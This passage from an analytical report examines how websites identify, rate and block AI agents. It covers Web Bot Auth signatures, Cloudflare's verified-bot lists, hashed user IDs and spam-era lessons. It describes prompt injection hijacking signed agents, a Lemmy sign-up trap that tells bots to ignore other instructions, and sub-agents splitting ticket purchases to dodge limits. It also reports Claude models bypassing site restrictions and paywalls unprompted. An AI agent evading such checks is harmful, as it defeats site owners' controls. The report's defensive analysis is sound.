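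This would supply the published refusal policy that Web Bot Auth lacks, and permissions beyond anything in DMARC. But it also serves DigiCert's commercial interests, because the credential has to come from DigiCert. Under DKIM, a bank makes its own keys and needs nobody's approval. Dickson and colleagues also write that DMARC "solved domain impersonation", although most popular domains don't enforce it and look-alike domains pass it. A program can connect directly to an IP address, so they are also wrong that every action by an agent begins with a DNS query. Blocking DNS lookups is therefore not enough unless the network also prevents direct connections.

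The IDC paper points out some of the proposal's weaknesses. A company with dozens of agents today may have hundreds within 18 months, and it would have to keep its DNS records current. Many companies already fail to maintain a much simpler list of mail servers for SPF. The proposal also assumes that agents declare themselves. Dickson and colleagues expect that if operators find the checks a nuisance, some will have their agents pose as humans or as more popular agents.

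### Who signs requests

Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, announced the first two drafts of Web Bot Auth to web engineers on 14 May 2025, along with a working demonstration. The drafts built on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests that the IETF published in 2024. In July Cloudflare began to accept signatures in its programme for verified bots. In August Lee's *The age of agents* announced a separate category for "signed agents", which act for individual users instead of a single company. The first in this category were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

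The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. By then the protocol had been in use for more than a year. Rijo gives the state of adoption in September 2026:

- Google has published instructions for checking signatures from its Google-Agent, but calls its use of the protocol experimental and signs only some requests. It advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and reverse DNS.
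- Amazon signs the browser traffic of agents on its Bedrock AgentCore service with a key for the whole service, and plans separate keys for each customer.
- OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests.
- Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard to build two payment schemes, the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, on the same foundation.

The card networks, which once acted against the sellers behind spam, are now helping to identify software that buys things.

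Meta followed in October 2026, signing some requests without announcing it. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, which sells protection against bots, noticed that requests from Muse and one of Meta's crawlers carried signatures from around 12 October. Segura thinks Meta is testing the protocol. He told Rijo that he had seen only "a relatively small number" of signed requests, so DataDome still has to recognise most of Meta's traffic by other means.

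Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. Rijo reports that machines now make more than 57 per cent of web requests, but this includes crawlers and other bots, whether they sign or not. Lists of companies that support the protocol are a poor substitute, since they include Google and Meta, which leave some requests unsigned.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls signing "the right move" for making machine traffic accountable, but objects that Cloudflare decides whose signatures its customers will widely trust. To get on Cloudflare's list, an operator must apply, meet the company's policy and send enough traffic, and it can drop off if its traffic falls. Anyone may publish a key under the open standard, but a small operator may still depend on Cloudflare's approval, much as small mail servers depend on Google's and Microsoft's filters.

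### Identity and intent

Even if every agent signed its requests, a website would know only whose agent it was dealing with, not whether to admit it. Reyzelman (2026) raises this objection to the web's new identity layer in *Intent, Not Identity*. Meunier and Major, designers of the Web Bot Auth protocol, agree that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. Browserbase told its customers that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of their agents, but the signature proves only that the request came from someone with Browserbase's key.

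Even an honest operator can't guarantee what an AI agent will do. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can't guarantee an agent's next action. An attacker can also take control of an agent through prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agent's requests would still carry valid signatures, just as mail from a hijacked account still passes DKIM.

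Defenders of signing reply that sites must be able to identify someone before they can hold them accountable. In *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Cloudflare complains that servers see only the intermediary, not the user behind it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, summarises the company's position as requiring that sites can recognise both the agent and its operator and hold them accountable. Cloudflare sells tools for doing this, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because a site that can't tell two operators apart can't complain to the right one or refuse one without refusing the other.

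Experience with email supports this reply, since an SPF pass was useful to receivers even though it didn't show that the sender was honest. The objection is right that a signature doesn't prove honesty, but that isn't a reason to do without signatures.

An agent could also state its purpose in an extra header and sign that too, as Meunier and Major suggest. If the statement were false, the site would have evidence that the operator's key had signed it. Certificates from outside companies are an alternative, but they have a poor record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

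A service can also limit what any visitor may do, without guessing their intentions. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises public services and businesses to make three checks before an agent does anything important: first the operator's signature, then whether the user's permission covers that exact action, and finally the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a requirement for fresh confirmation from the user. These limits still help when an agent works inside the customer's own browser, where the service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer.

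Some operators will choose not to sign. In *Thank you and follow up*, a November 2025 discussion on the working group's mailing list, one participant argued that many legitimate bots have good reasons not to identify themselves. Brent Maynard of the network company Akamai agreed with another participant that "misbehave" was too broad to define usefully. An operator can't be sure what it risks by identifying itself if sites can't agree on what counts as misbehaviour.

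### Users, instances and sub-agents

A signature may also cover too large a group. As long as Amazon signs with one key for its whole service, a site that receives abuse from one customer's agent can't use the signature to tell that customer from the rest. Email has the same problem when a provider's customers share a mail server and one of them gets it blocklisted. In November 2026 Cloudflare introduced a Hashed User ID. Rijo reports that it lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without shutting out the others. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take this kind of identification to standards bodies, but it hasn't named the members.

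Chan and colleagues propose a more complete scheme, though as a research agenda rather than a finished system. One part, identity binding, would link an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible, as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

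Another part is the agent ID, which uniquely identifies each instance of an agent. An instance is one copy working for one user, with its own memory and tools. The ID matters because an agent can create sub-agents and divide a harmful task among them. Suppose a ticket site allows four tickets per buyer, and an agent creates 50 sub-agents that buy four each. The purchases would appear to come from 50 ordinary customers. If every sub-agent carried an ID that led back to the original agent, the site's operator could tell that one buyer had taken all 200 tickets. Login tokens can't reliably do this today, because each works only with a particular service and doesn't connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

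Web Bot Auth can record part of such a chain. If Jones's agent uses another company's remote browser, both can sign the same request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. This proves that the browser passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to future work. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying a chain of several delegations, in which each step should narrow what the next agent may do.

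Many organisations can't trace their agents internally either. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. If a website complained about a signed request from a company that uses shared keys, the company might be unable to tell which of its agents sent it.

More precise identifiers also carry more risk. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal IDs, or use leaked logs to learn which agents are worth attacking and which services they use. They don't recommend binding every agent to a legal identity, because losing anonymity could endanger users or deter whistleblowers. Meunier and Major likewise advise that a key should represent a company or role, not an individual. A website would then have to rely on the operator to identify the customer responsible.

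## Reputation and blocking applied to AI agents

Once a website can recognise an operator, it can keep a record of how that operator's agents behave and refuse those that misbehave. Many sites leave much of this work to screening companies such as Cloudflare, just as small mail servers rely on blocklists to screen email.

### Limits, challenges and lists

Besides the IP address and the User-Agent line, a site can examine the technical details of a visitor's encrypted connection, which can hint at what software the visitor is using. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains that all these signals are imprecise because the site doesn't control the visitor's software.

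The simplest measure is a rate limit. A site might allow each visitor 10 requests per second. If many people appear to share an address, for example through a VPN (a service that relays its customers' traffic), the site might allow that address 100. Visitors who exceed the limit typically get a 429 ("too many requests") reply. A site can also give a suspicious visitor a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, or refuse the request with a 403 reply.

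Bots on approved lists are exceptions to this treatment. For a bot to join Cloudflare's list, *Verified bots* requires its operator to identify it reliably, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent name, or reverse DNS. The bot must also obey robots.txt (the file listing the pages a site's owner wants bots to leave alone), keep to a reasonable request rate, and not attack sites or evade their owners' wishes. An older version of the rules, *Verified Bots Policy*, also required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that the bot would appear in the company's traffic samples.

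Cloudflare can remove a service whose traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, or whose addresses an attacker has taken over. According to sysdesign-wiki, Cloudflare took this kind of action in August 2025 against the AI search company Perplexity, which it accused of using crawlers that hid their identity. Its evidence came from a controlled experiment and from traffic across its customers' sites. In October 2026, Cloudflare introduced continuous checks on whether listed bots obey robots.txt and slow down after a 429 ("too many requests") response (*Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026). These checks are closer to an email sender's reputation, which changes with every message, than to a one-time entry test.

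Being on the list doesn't guarantee a bot access to a site. Cloudflare's default settings used to exempt verified bots from blocking, but site owners can now make their own choices. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) describes separate settings for search bots, agents and bots that collect training data, with an option to protect only the pages that carry advertising.

### One abusive customer among thousands

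Reputation works badly when thousands of people share an agent service. Suppose 10,000 customers use one service to visit a shop. Of these, 9,990 make 20 requests a day each, or about 200,000 in total. The other ten use their agents to test stolen card numbers and make 10,000 requests a day each. A third of the service's traffic is abusive, but it comes from only one customer in a thousand. A shop that judges the service as a whole must either accept the fraud or turn away 9,990 honest people.

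Google, which runs the widely used challenge system reCAPTCHA, told web engineers in *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) that agents are "guilty by association". So much abuse is automated that security systems spend much of their effort detecting automation. Google wanted operators to attach a pseudonym to each user's traffic, so that sites could build a reputation for each user without learning who it was. It also wanted a way to tell an operator that a particular visit had gone badly, which is feedback that email services often lack about their own customers.

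Cloudflare divides listed bots into "direct" ones, which a single operator controls, and "intermediaries", which many people can direct. A site may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting everyone who uses it. In November 2026, Cloudflare addressed this problem in a paper by Bryan Becker. According to Rijo, its main principle is that users and sites should keep the same relationship and security responsibilities whether or not an agent stands between them. Sites used to be able to block VPNs and ask visitors to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, but gives no figure for the current share.

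Its most practical proposal for dealing with one bad customer is the hashed user ID, which works as follows:

1. Jones's agent visits shop.example and logs in with Jones's username.
2. Cloudflare, which screens the shop's traffic, turns the username into a code without storing the name.
3. The same username always produces the same code at this shop, but the code is unique to the shop's own site.
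4. If Brown uses the same agent service for fraud, the shop can block Brown's code and still admit Jones.

The tool is older than the November paper. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, presented it as a defence against fake and hijacked accounts. Lee argues that attackers can easily change IP addresses but find it much harder to keep producing believable accounts. Cloudflare had already added a dashboard for investigating accounts by their codes, according to *Follow the thread* (2026). Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes the feature as optional and available to large customers in early access.

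The hashed ID solves the shared-service problem for logged-in customers, but it can't tell apart people whose agents only read pages. Because each site has its own codes, Brown can also start again at the next shop. The ID also depends on agents logging in as their users, which some companies no longer want. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reports that American Express told its customers in November 2026 that agents using their credentials might no longer be able to connect.

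Cloudflare is also experimenting with having intermediaries forward information about the end user with each request. This could work without a login, but sites would have to trust the intermediary to report accurately, and users would give up some privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone needs to identify agents and what identification means for the people they act for. A shop that wants to stop someone from returning only needs to recognise that person's next visit, so a pseudonym is enough.

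### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare believes that any system for controlling access can have only two of three properties, a limit it calls the "rate limit trilemma". The properties are decentralisation, which means that no single body decides who takes part; anonymity, which means that visitors needn't reveal who they are; and accountability, which means that bad behaviour has consequences for the visitor.

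| Properties kept | Cloudflare's example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| decentralised and anonymous | the web by default | a blocked visitor returns with a new account and a clean record |
| decentralised and accountable | logging in to a site through an account elsewhere | the visitor reveals their activity to a third party |
| anonymous and accountable | no widely used system | some body has to set and enforce rules |

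Cloudflare calls this a "fundamental tension" but doesn't prove it. Email suggests that the tension is real but less strict than Cloudflare claims. Anyone can run a mail server, and a domain's owner can hide behind a registration service, so email is decentralised and fairly anonymous. But a spammer who ruins a domain's reputation still loses something, because receivers distrust new domains. Similarly, in Friedman and Resnick's model, most of the benefits of cooperation survive free name changes if newcomers accept worse treatment at first. The model's players can all look up each other's records, which might not be possible in a real decentralised system. Still, a system can have a good deal of all three properties if honest newcomers accept being distrusted at first.

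In their alternative, a trusted intermediary issues each person one name that they cannot replace. This provides anonymity and accountability but gives up decentralisation, as Cloudflare's claim predicts.

Privacy Pass, a system that Cloudflare has supported since 2019, is a harder test of reputation and blocking. An issuer gives a visitor tokens after some check, such as a solved challenge. The visitor gives one to a site, which can confirm that a trusted issuer made it but can't tell who received it or link it to an earlier visit. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day.

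Privacy Pass protects anonymity well but provides little accountability. If a visitor receives 100 tokens and starts overloading a site after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Sites also cannot tell an issuer that its tokens are reaching abusers. New issuers therefore find it hard to show that their tokens are worth accepting, which favours established issuers.

Cloudflare is helping to develop a successor, Anonymous Credit Tokens, which would let visitors prove a good history with a service without revealing which past visitor they were. This would add accountability at that service while preserving anonymity, and every service could run its own scheme. But a visitor with a bad history could discard the credential and return as a newcomer, so the service would have to distrust newcomers or rely on someone to limit each person to one credential. Cloudflare regards decentralisation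 as mandatory on the open web and admits that nobody fully knows yet how to combine it with anonymity and accountability. In its research, it therefore treats the trilemma as a problem to reduce, which fits the evidence better than a strict choice of two out of three.

### Agents turned away

In autumn 2026 many new personal agents couldn't get into the sites their owners used most. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes blocks for security, blocks of agents that a site mistakes for scrapers, and blocks that a company chooses to impose.

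In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that it planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Amazon couldn't use robots.txt because Muse gave no name for the file to list. Manic's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports that Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead, since it could no longer use the main American law against computer intrusion.

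Amazon's motive may have little to do with abuse. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers like Amazon to resist agents because they can sell human shoppers' attention to advertisers and tempt those shoppers into extra purchases. Shopify, which provides online stores for other businesses, welcomed Muse. A better reputation wouldn't help an agent with a retailer that depends on ads, because even a perfectly behaved agent doesn't see them.

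Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes The Verge's account of the position in October:

| Company | Policy towards agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | blocks Muse; users report that agents from xAI, OpenAI and Instinct also fail |
| Delta Air Lines | prevents agents from booking tickets for users |
| Yelp | admits only agents that pay for its data |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | block agents from customer accounts, citing security |
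| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | let Muse shop under partnerships with Meta |
| Shopify | opened its network of stores to agents |

Users also reported that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, but neither company had confirmed a block. Some failures are accidental, since a shop's sales department can sign an agreement with Meta while its security system still rejects everything that looks automated. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that prompts to prove the visitor is human stopped agents even at Walmart, a Meta partner. Meta, Walmart, the payment company Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for how agents deal with businesses.

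These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured how often sites refuse agents overall or how many agents visit without declaring themselves. Undeclared agents would be hard to count because an agent working in its user's own browser can look exactly like the user. Cloudflare's investigation of Perplexity concerned one company, so it doesn't show how common undeclared agents are.

### The obstacles reported to Schneier

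The agent that wrote to Schneier (or the person who posed as one) gave an unusually detailed account of which checks stopped it. Its rules also forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks. After 20 of its 24 hours it reported these obstacles:

| Obstacle | What the sender reported |
|---|---|
| Challenges | CAPTCHAs stopped it at Substack, two DNS services, four servers of the social network Mastodon and most of those of Lemmy, a network of discussion forums |
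| Address reputation | GitHub refused its data-centre address; Hacker News let it register but then hid its posts |
| Account age | a Lemmy server deleted a post because the account was under seven days old |
| Payment delay | Stripe, PayPal and three marketplaces would have paid out too late |
| Computing cost | Reddit's sign-up page needed a full browser, which didn't fit in the rented server's memory |

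Identity checks had stopped the agent "zero times". It had also tried a marketplace where agents do paid tasks, which asked for no identification. But the only task that could pay out in time required a stake of $13.27, more than the wallet held, for a prize of $10.50.

A reader asked Schneier how autonomous such senders were, and suggested that a person might be posing as an AI. Schneier answered "Possibly", adding that both of the emails he had published read like AI writing. If a person did the work, the case shows little about what an agent can do alone. The sites could still have refused the sender as described, since they would have seen the same data-centre address and new accounts, but nobody at the sites has confirmed the refusals.

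The sender's conclusion about identity checks also calls for caution. The sender never reached an identity check because simpler checks came first, and its rules would have stopped it from evading one anyway. The case therefore doesn't show whether identity checks would have stopped an agent willing to evade them.

The second email came from a sender who also claimed to be an autonomous agent. It had surveyed Lemmy's sign-up forms and found 257 servers that required an application. Eight of these, about 3 per cent, included an instruction meant for language models. The eight servers had about 67,000 of the network's 530,000 users. On the largest, the instruction was for bots to ignore everything else and answer a sum. A person would skip this, but a naive model would obey and reveal itself. The trap is easy to set up, but the sender expected it to work only on unsophisticated models.

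### When declaring doesn't pay

The first sender's main complaint was that it began every post by declaring itself an AI, but sites treated it like a scraper that didn't identify itself. "Declared and undeclared draw the same 403," it said. It concluded that sites were giving agents every reason to hide.

The choice facing an operator comes down to this:

```
declaring pays if   d × v  >  h × v − c × L
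```

Here d is the chance that a site admits a declared agent, h is the chance that it admits a hidden one, v is the value of getting in, c is the chance that someone traces a hidden agent to its operator, and L is what the operator then loses. As an invented example, suppose getting in is worth 10 cents, and sites admit 60 per cent of hidden agents but only 30 per cent of declared ones. Declaring earns an average of 3 cents per attempt, and hiding earns 6 cents minus the expected penalty. If someone traces one hidden attempt in 100, declaring earns more only if the operator loses more than $3 each time it is traced.

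If sites refuse declared and undeclared agents equally often, operators have no reason to declare their agents except the fear of being discovered. Meta could lose its agreements with Walmart and other retailers if it were discovered, but someone who rents a server for a day under a throwaway name has almost nothing to lose. Declaring an agent also makes it easier to block, since a site can refuse a named agent with one line in robots.txt. Amazon could not do this with Muse, but it found another way to block it.

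The only evidence that sites refuse declared agents as often as undeclared ones is one sender's experience and scattered reports. That sender also declared itself in ordinary text, which automated checks don't look for and anyone could copy. It could have declared itself properly with a signature, but only at sites that check signatures and are willing to admit an unknown operator. Browserbase, which signs its customers' requests, compares the signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

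Some screening companies try to reward openness. In *Verified Agents*, Edge Network promises to reserve aggressive treatment for automation that refuses to identify itself. Cloudflare finds that some large operators accept being identifiable in exchange for predictable access. An operator could test the promise by sending the same harmless requests to a sample of sites, signing half of the requests, and publishing how many signed and unsigned requests got through.

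Legitimate companies complied with email authentication mandates because they could usually expect authenticated mail to be delivered. An operator that identifies its agent honestly can't expect access to a site that refuses all agents for commercial reasons. Such a site is within its rights, but if many popular sites do the same, operators who want to serve their customers have a reason to disguise their agents as people. Security checks then become less accurate at sites that would have accepted an honest agent.

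### New accounts, sites and histories

Hidden agents are harder to deal with if they can immediately replace a blocked identity. The first sender reported setting up its own mail server and a website within its 24 hours. Some services deliberately make it easy to start quickly. By June 2026, Cloudflare itself offered temporary accounts that an agent could use before any person claimed them.

Fraudsters were creating accounts in bulk before agents became common. Lee describes attackers who maintain thousands or even millions of fake accounts. In one month, a business he cites found that more than half of its 1,000 new users were fakes exploiting a free trial. Cloudflare therefore looks for warning signs when someone signs up, such as a disposable email address or a random string of characters for a name. Checking at sign-up matters because a site that waits until an account is misused has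 already paid for the free trial.

Many sites also treat an account's age as evidence of good faith, as in the seven-day rule that caught Schneier's correspondent. Such a rule works against an agent with a one-day deadline, but a patient operator can open many accounts and wait. Payment delays have the same weakness. To get more out of age, a site can ask for a history of normal activity, and agents make the biggest difference to this check.

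An operator who wants 100 accounts with a month of believable activity could hire a person to spend five minutes a day on each. That would take 250 hours and cost $5,000 at $20 an hour. An agent that did the same work for a cent per account per day would cost $30 in total. These costs are also invented, but any large fall in them would make it affordable to discard identities that were once too expensive to throw away, just as a fall in the cost of probation does for a spammer.

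A site can respond by demanding a longer history, but this hurts honest newcomers and barely affects someone whose accounts run automatically. It works better to count things that an agent can't produce by writing plausible text, such as completed, undisputed payments or a stake that the visitor loses by misbehaving. The marketplace's $13.27 stake kept out a visitor with $4.75 in its wallet, but it would also have kept out an honest visitor with the same balance.

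### Who decides?

As histories become easier to fake, sites will probably lean more on companies that see traffic across many sites and can notice when one operator runs hundreds of accounts. This reliance gives a few companies a lot of power over who can use the web. Agent Community describes Cloudflare's list as both quality control for its paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

The procedure partly supports the second description. An operator whose application fails can't find out why from the dashboard, and Cloudflare tells it to contact customer support. Cloudflare also competes with some of the businesses it judges. When it created the signed agents category, it included both Browserbase and its own similar service, Browser Rendering. Lee disclosed this, and there is no evidence that Cloudflare favoured its own product, but rivals have to trust that it won't.

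Cloudflare replies that each site decides for itself whom to admit, and that anyone can look up its directory of bots. Web Bot Auth is an open protocol that other screening companies can use. On anonymous credentials, Cloudflare writes that "No single gatekeeper should control participation", and that sites should be free to choose which issuers they trust. It proposes testing any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. Cloudflare thinks the work should stop if the only signal sites accept is a certificate from particular device makers.

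It also argues that the alternative is worse. If sites can't tell good visitors from bad, many will require an account to read anything, or sell their content to AI companies, and people will depend on even fewer large platforms. But it concedes that a system built to prove one harmless fact can later be used to demand proof of others. A token that now proves that a visitor solved a challenge could later require a recent phone or an account with Apple or Google.

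The reply is convincing about the protocol and the credentials, which anyone can adopt, but less convincing about the list. Site owners can overrule Cloudflare's classification of a bot, but most have neither the time nor the data to investigate an unfamiliar operator, so they will tend to accept it. Cloudflare could answer much of the criticism by telling rejected operators which requirements they failed, and by letting someone outside the company hear appeals from applicants that compete with its products.

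## Would what worked on spam work on agents?

Rate limits, blocklists and signature checks can stop an agent whatever model it runs on. Some researchers therefore want society to rely mainly on infrastructure policing and less on model-level control. Their argument has three premises:

1. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, nobody can recall them.
2. To do harm, an agent has to reach a target, and it can only get there through some service.
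3. That service can refuse a harmful act without knowing which model is behind it.

Few dispute that released models can't be recalled. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that a developer has no logs of what people do with a downloaded model, and that people who can't remove its refusals themselves can download a copy with the refusals already removed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* values such models because they can truly belong to their users, but accepts that they remove "the possibility of gatekeeping". Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, so policy has to focus on the effects of that misuse.

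### The argument from phishing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of the argument in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, and their main example comes from email. Suppose someone asks a model to write a message telling an employee that a project deadline is close, with a link to the details. The message is phishing only if the link leads to a malicious page, and the model never sees the page. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse to write ordinary office emails. The recipient's mail server can check the link against a list of known malicious addresses, and it may have handled many other messages containing the same link.

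Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly at "attack surfaces", the places where attackers put a model's output to use. They say email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses are the best defence against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested how much outside checks add when agents from different organisations deal with each other. In a simulation, they tried 14 kinds of attack on agents running five different models, with and without a checkpoint in front of them. The checkpoint verified who had sent a request, whether a trusted organisation vouched for the sender, and whether the agent's model, tools and instructions were the approved ones. Without it, some models refused attacks that others carried out. The checkpoint raised the failure rate of requests from outsiders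 with no credentials from 20 to 100 per cent. Cutting off a partner organisation that attackers had taken over, much like blocklisting it, raised the failure rate of those attacks from 37 to 93 per cent.

Overall, the checks raised the share of attacks contained from 43 to 84 per cent. That supports the claim that a service can refuse harmful acts without relying on the model's judgement, but about one attack in six still succeeded. The checkpoint isn't designed to catch instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. It also depends on organisations being honest about their agents, because each one decides which models and instructions to approve. A criminal group could approve an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards and vouch for it until other organisations noticed and cut the group off.

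### What each side concedes

The best-known reply is Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). Cullen accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor make several important points and that some safety measures belong in the system around a model or the setting where people use it. But Cullen thinks that others make sense in the model itself and that blanket statements ruling out either approach are unhelpful.

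The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think training models to refuse is useless. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They accept that the developer of a closed model can find misuse by reviewing an account's past activity, and that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people. They also admit that defences outside the model impose "a great cost on the rest of society", which has to adapt to whatever developers release.

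They disagree mostly about who has the information needed to recognise a harmful act. A mail server has more information than the model about a phishing email. But the model has all the information it needs to recognise an abusive image, and the image may never pass through a service that could check it. The premise that harm has to travel through a service also fails when a person learns something dangerous from a model running on their own computer.

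Model-level controls and outside infrastructure can work together. Chan and colleagues compare the controls to driver training, and the infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. A service could give operators a reason to keep certain safeguards in place by refusing agents that lack them, much as browsers warn people about unencrypted websites.

Nobody can recall a released model, which also supports the other side because it makes the release decision more important. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter pre-release checks for more capable models, and suggests that developers may one day give some models' parameters only to verified users. The UK's AI Security Institute recommends giving outside auditors full access to a model so that they can also assess what it might do after someone modifies it. It also notes that developers sometimes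 release open-weight models with content filters, though an operator who runs the model privately can leave them out.

One part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case now looks weaker. They cited their earlier work as showing that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least in the automated search for software flaws. By July 2026, Rescorla was saying that existing models could mount sophisticated cyberattacks and that the situation favoured attackers. He adds that the best open models have historically been about six months to a year behind the best closed ones, although some recent open models compete with closed ones on certain tasks. Restrictions on closed models can therefore give defenders a few months to prepare before criminals can download open models with similar abilities.

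### How many failures are bearable?

Even if Gmail stops 99.9 per cent of unwanted mail, up to 15 million messages a day get through. People put up with this because most of these messages waste only a few seconds of the recipient's time. The same success rate may be far too low when a single failure does serious damage.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts to get into a company's systems, and the company's defences stop each one with a probability of 0.999. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

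```
1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%
```

The chance depends on the number of attempts as well as on the quality of the defences:

| Attempts | 99.9% stopped | 99.99% stopped | 99.999% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk from 1,000 attempts down to 1 per cent, the company would have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000.

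Real attempts are rarely independent. If an agent keeps repeating an attack that the defences recognise, the thousandth attempt is no more likely to work than the first. But if the agent learns from each refusal, its chances improve and the formula understates the risk.

The company can also stop the agent before it makes all 1,000 attempts. Blocking it after 50 failures cuts the risk from 63 to 4.9 per cent without any improvement in the defences. Blocklists cut off mail servers in the same way. But an agent that can return under 20 new identities can still make all 1,000 attempts, so the price of a new identity matters even more for agents than for spam.

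Another option is to limit the damage from failures. Chan and colleagues suggest rollbacks, which are ways to cancel or undo what an agent has done, and Loosemore recommends that services give customers a receipt and a way to reverse an agent's actions. A shop can cancel an order and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can undo the theft of data.

### More than one way in

Mail from outside reaches a company by one protocol, at servers the company lists in DNS, so the company can put all its checks there. But an agent can use the company's website, mobile app, API or payment page. Different teams or suppliers often run these, and a block on one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

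Checks on the sender are least useful when an agent works inside its user's own browser or app and looks just like the customer. Behaviour sometimes shows that a session is automated, but not whether the customer authorised the action. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login only as evidence that someone controls the account. Services should also prepare, on this advice, both for a future in which agents declare themselves and can be checked, and for one in which many don't and the checks cover only those that do.

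Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", which would keep agents' traffic with a service separate from other traffic. During an attack, the service could then slow or close the agent channel without cutting off its human customers. But an operator has no reason to use the agent channel if the ordinary one gives better access, and the same problem discourages agents from declaring themselves.

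Identification also needs wide adoption, but Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks, and tools that let people review or stop an agent's actions, help even if few others adopt them. A bank can immediately require a new confirmation for large transfers, whatever other banks do and whoever requests the transfer.

### Acts that happen only once

A mailbox provider can judge a sender because the sender does roughly the same thing thousands of times. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that, with closed models, an account that has made hundreds of requests is easier to judge than a single request, and that after an attack, investigators can use it as evidence of what the earlier requests were for.

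A good record says little about rare events. Suppose an operator's agents have made 10,000 requests to a website without doing any harm. If three requests in every 10,000 were harmful on average, the site would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a clean record like this one:

```
(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 = 5%
```

The site therefore can't confidently rule out a rate as high as three in 10,000. If the operator then makes a million requests a day, 300 of them could be harmful. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the site would need a record of about three million harmless requests. Even that assumes the agents will keep behaving as they have, but someone planning a single serious crime would make sure every earlier request looked harmless.

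Serious attacks usually take several steps, some of which repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who scans social media profiles, sends a phishing email, hijacks an account, steals data and hides the traces. A service might notice the scanning or the unusual login. But each step can take place at a different company, and perhaps no single company sees enough to recognise the attack. Blocklists solved this problem for spam by combining reports from many receivers. Companies would have to share signs of agent misconduct in the same way, but much of this information is more private than a mail server's address.

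### Agents that look for another route

Spammers eventually got around every measure, but people had to work out how. When access providers blocked port 25, botnets began sending through the providers' own mail servers, and the spam came back in about a month. An agent can work out a way around a measure itself while carrying out a task. Error messages that help honest operators fix problems can also help a determined agent decide what to try next.

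This has already happened without any criminal involved. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its Claude models. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), some models got around restrictions to reach data that a service offered only for a fee. Nobody had told them to defeat the restrictions.

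Having many entrances is more dangerous when an agent can switch between them. Suppose a company has ten entrances, each with a 90 per cent chance of being secure. An old-fashioned bot that knows two of them has a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one open. An agent that tries all ten has a 65 per cent chance. Both figures assume that the entrances fail independently.

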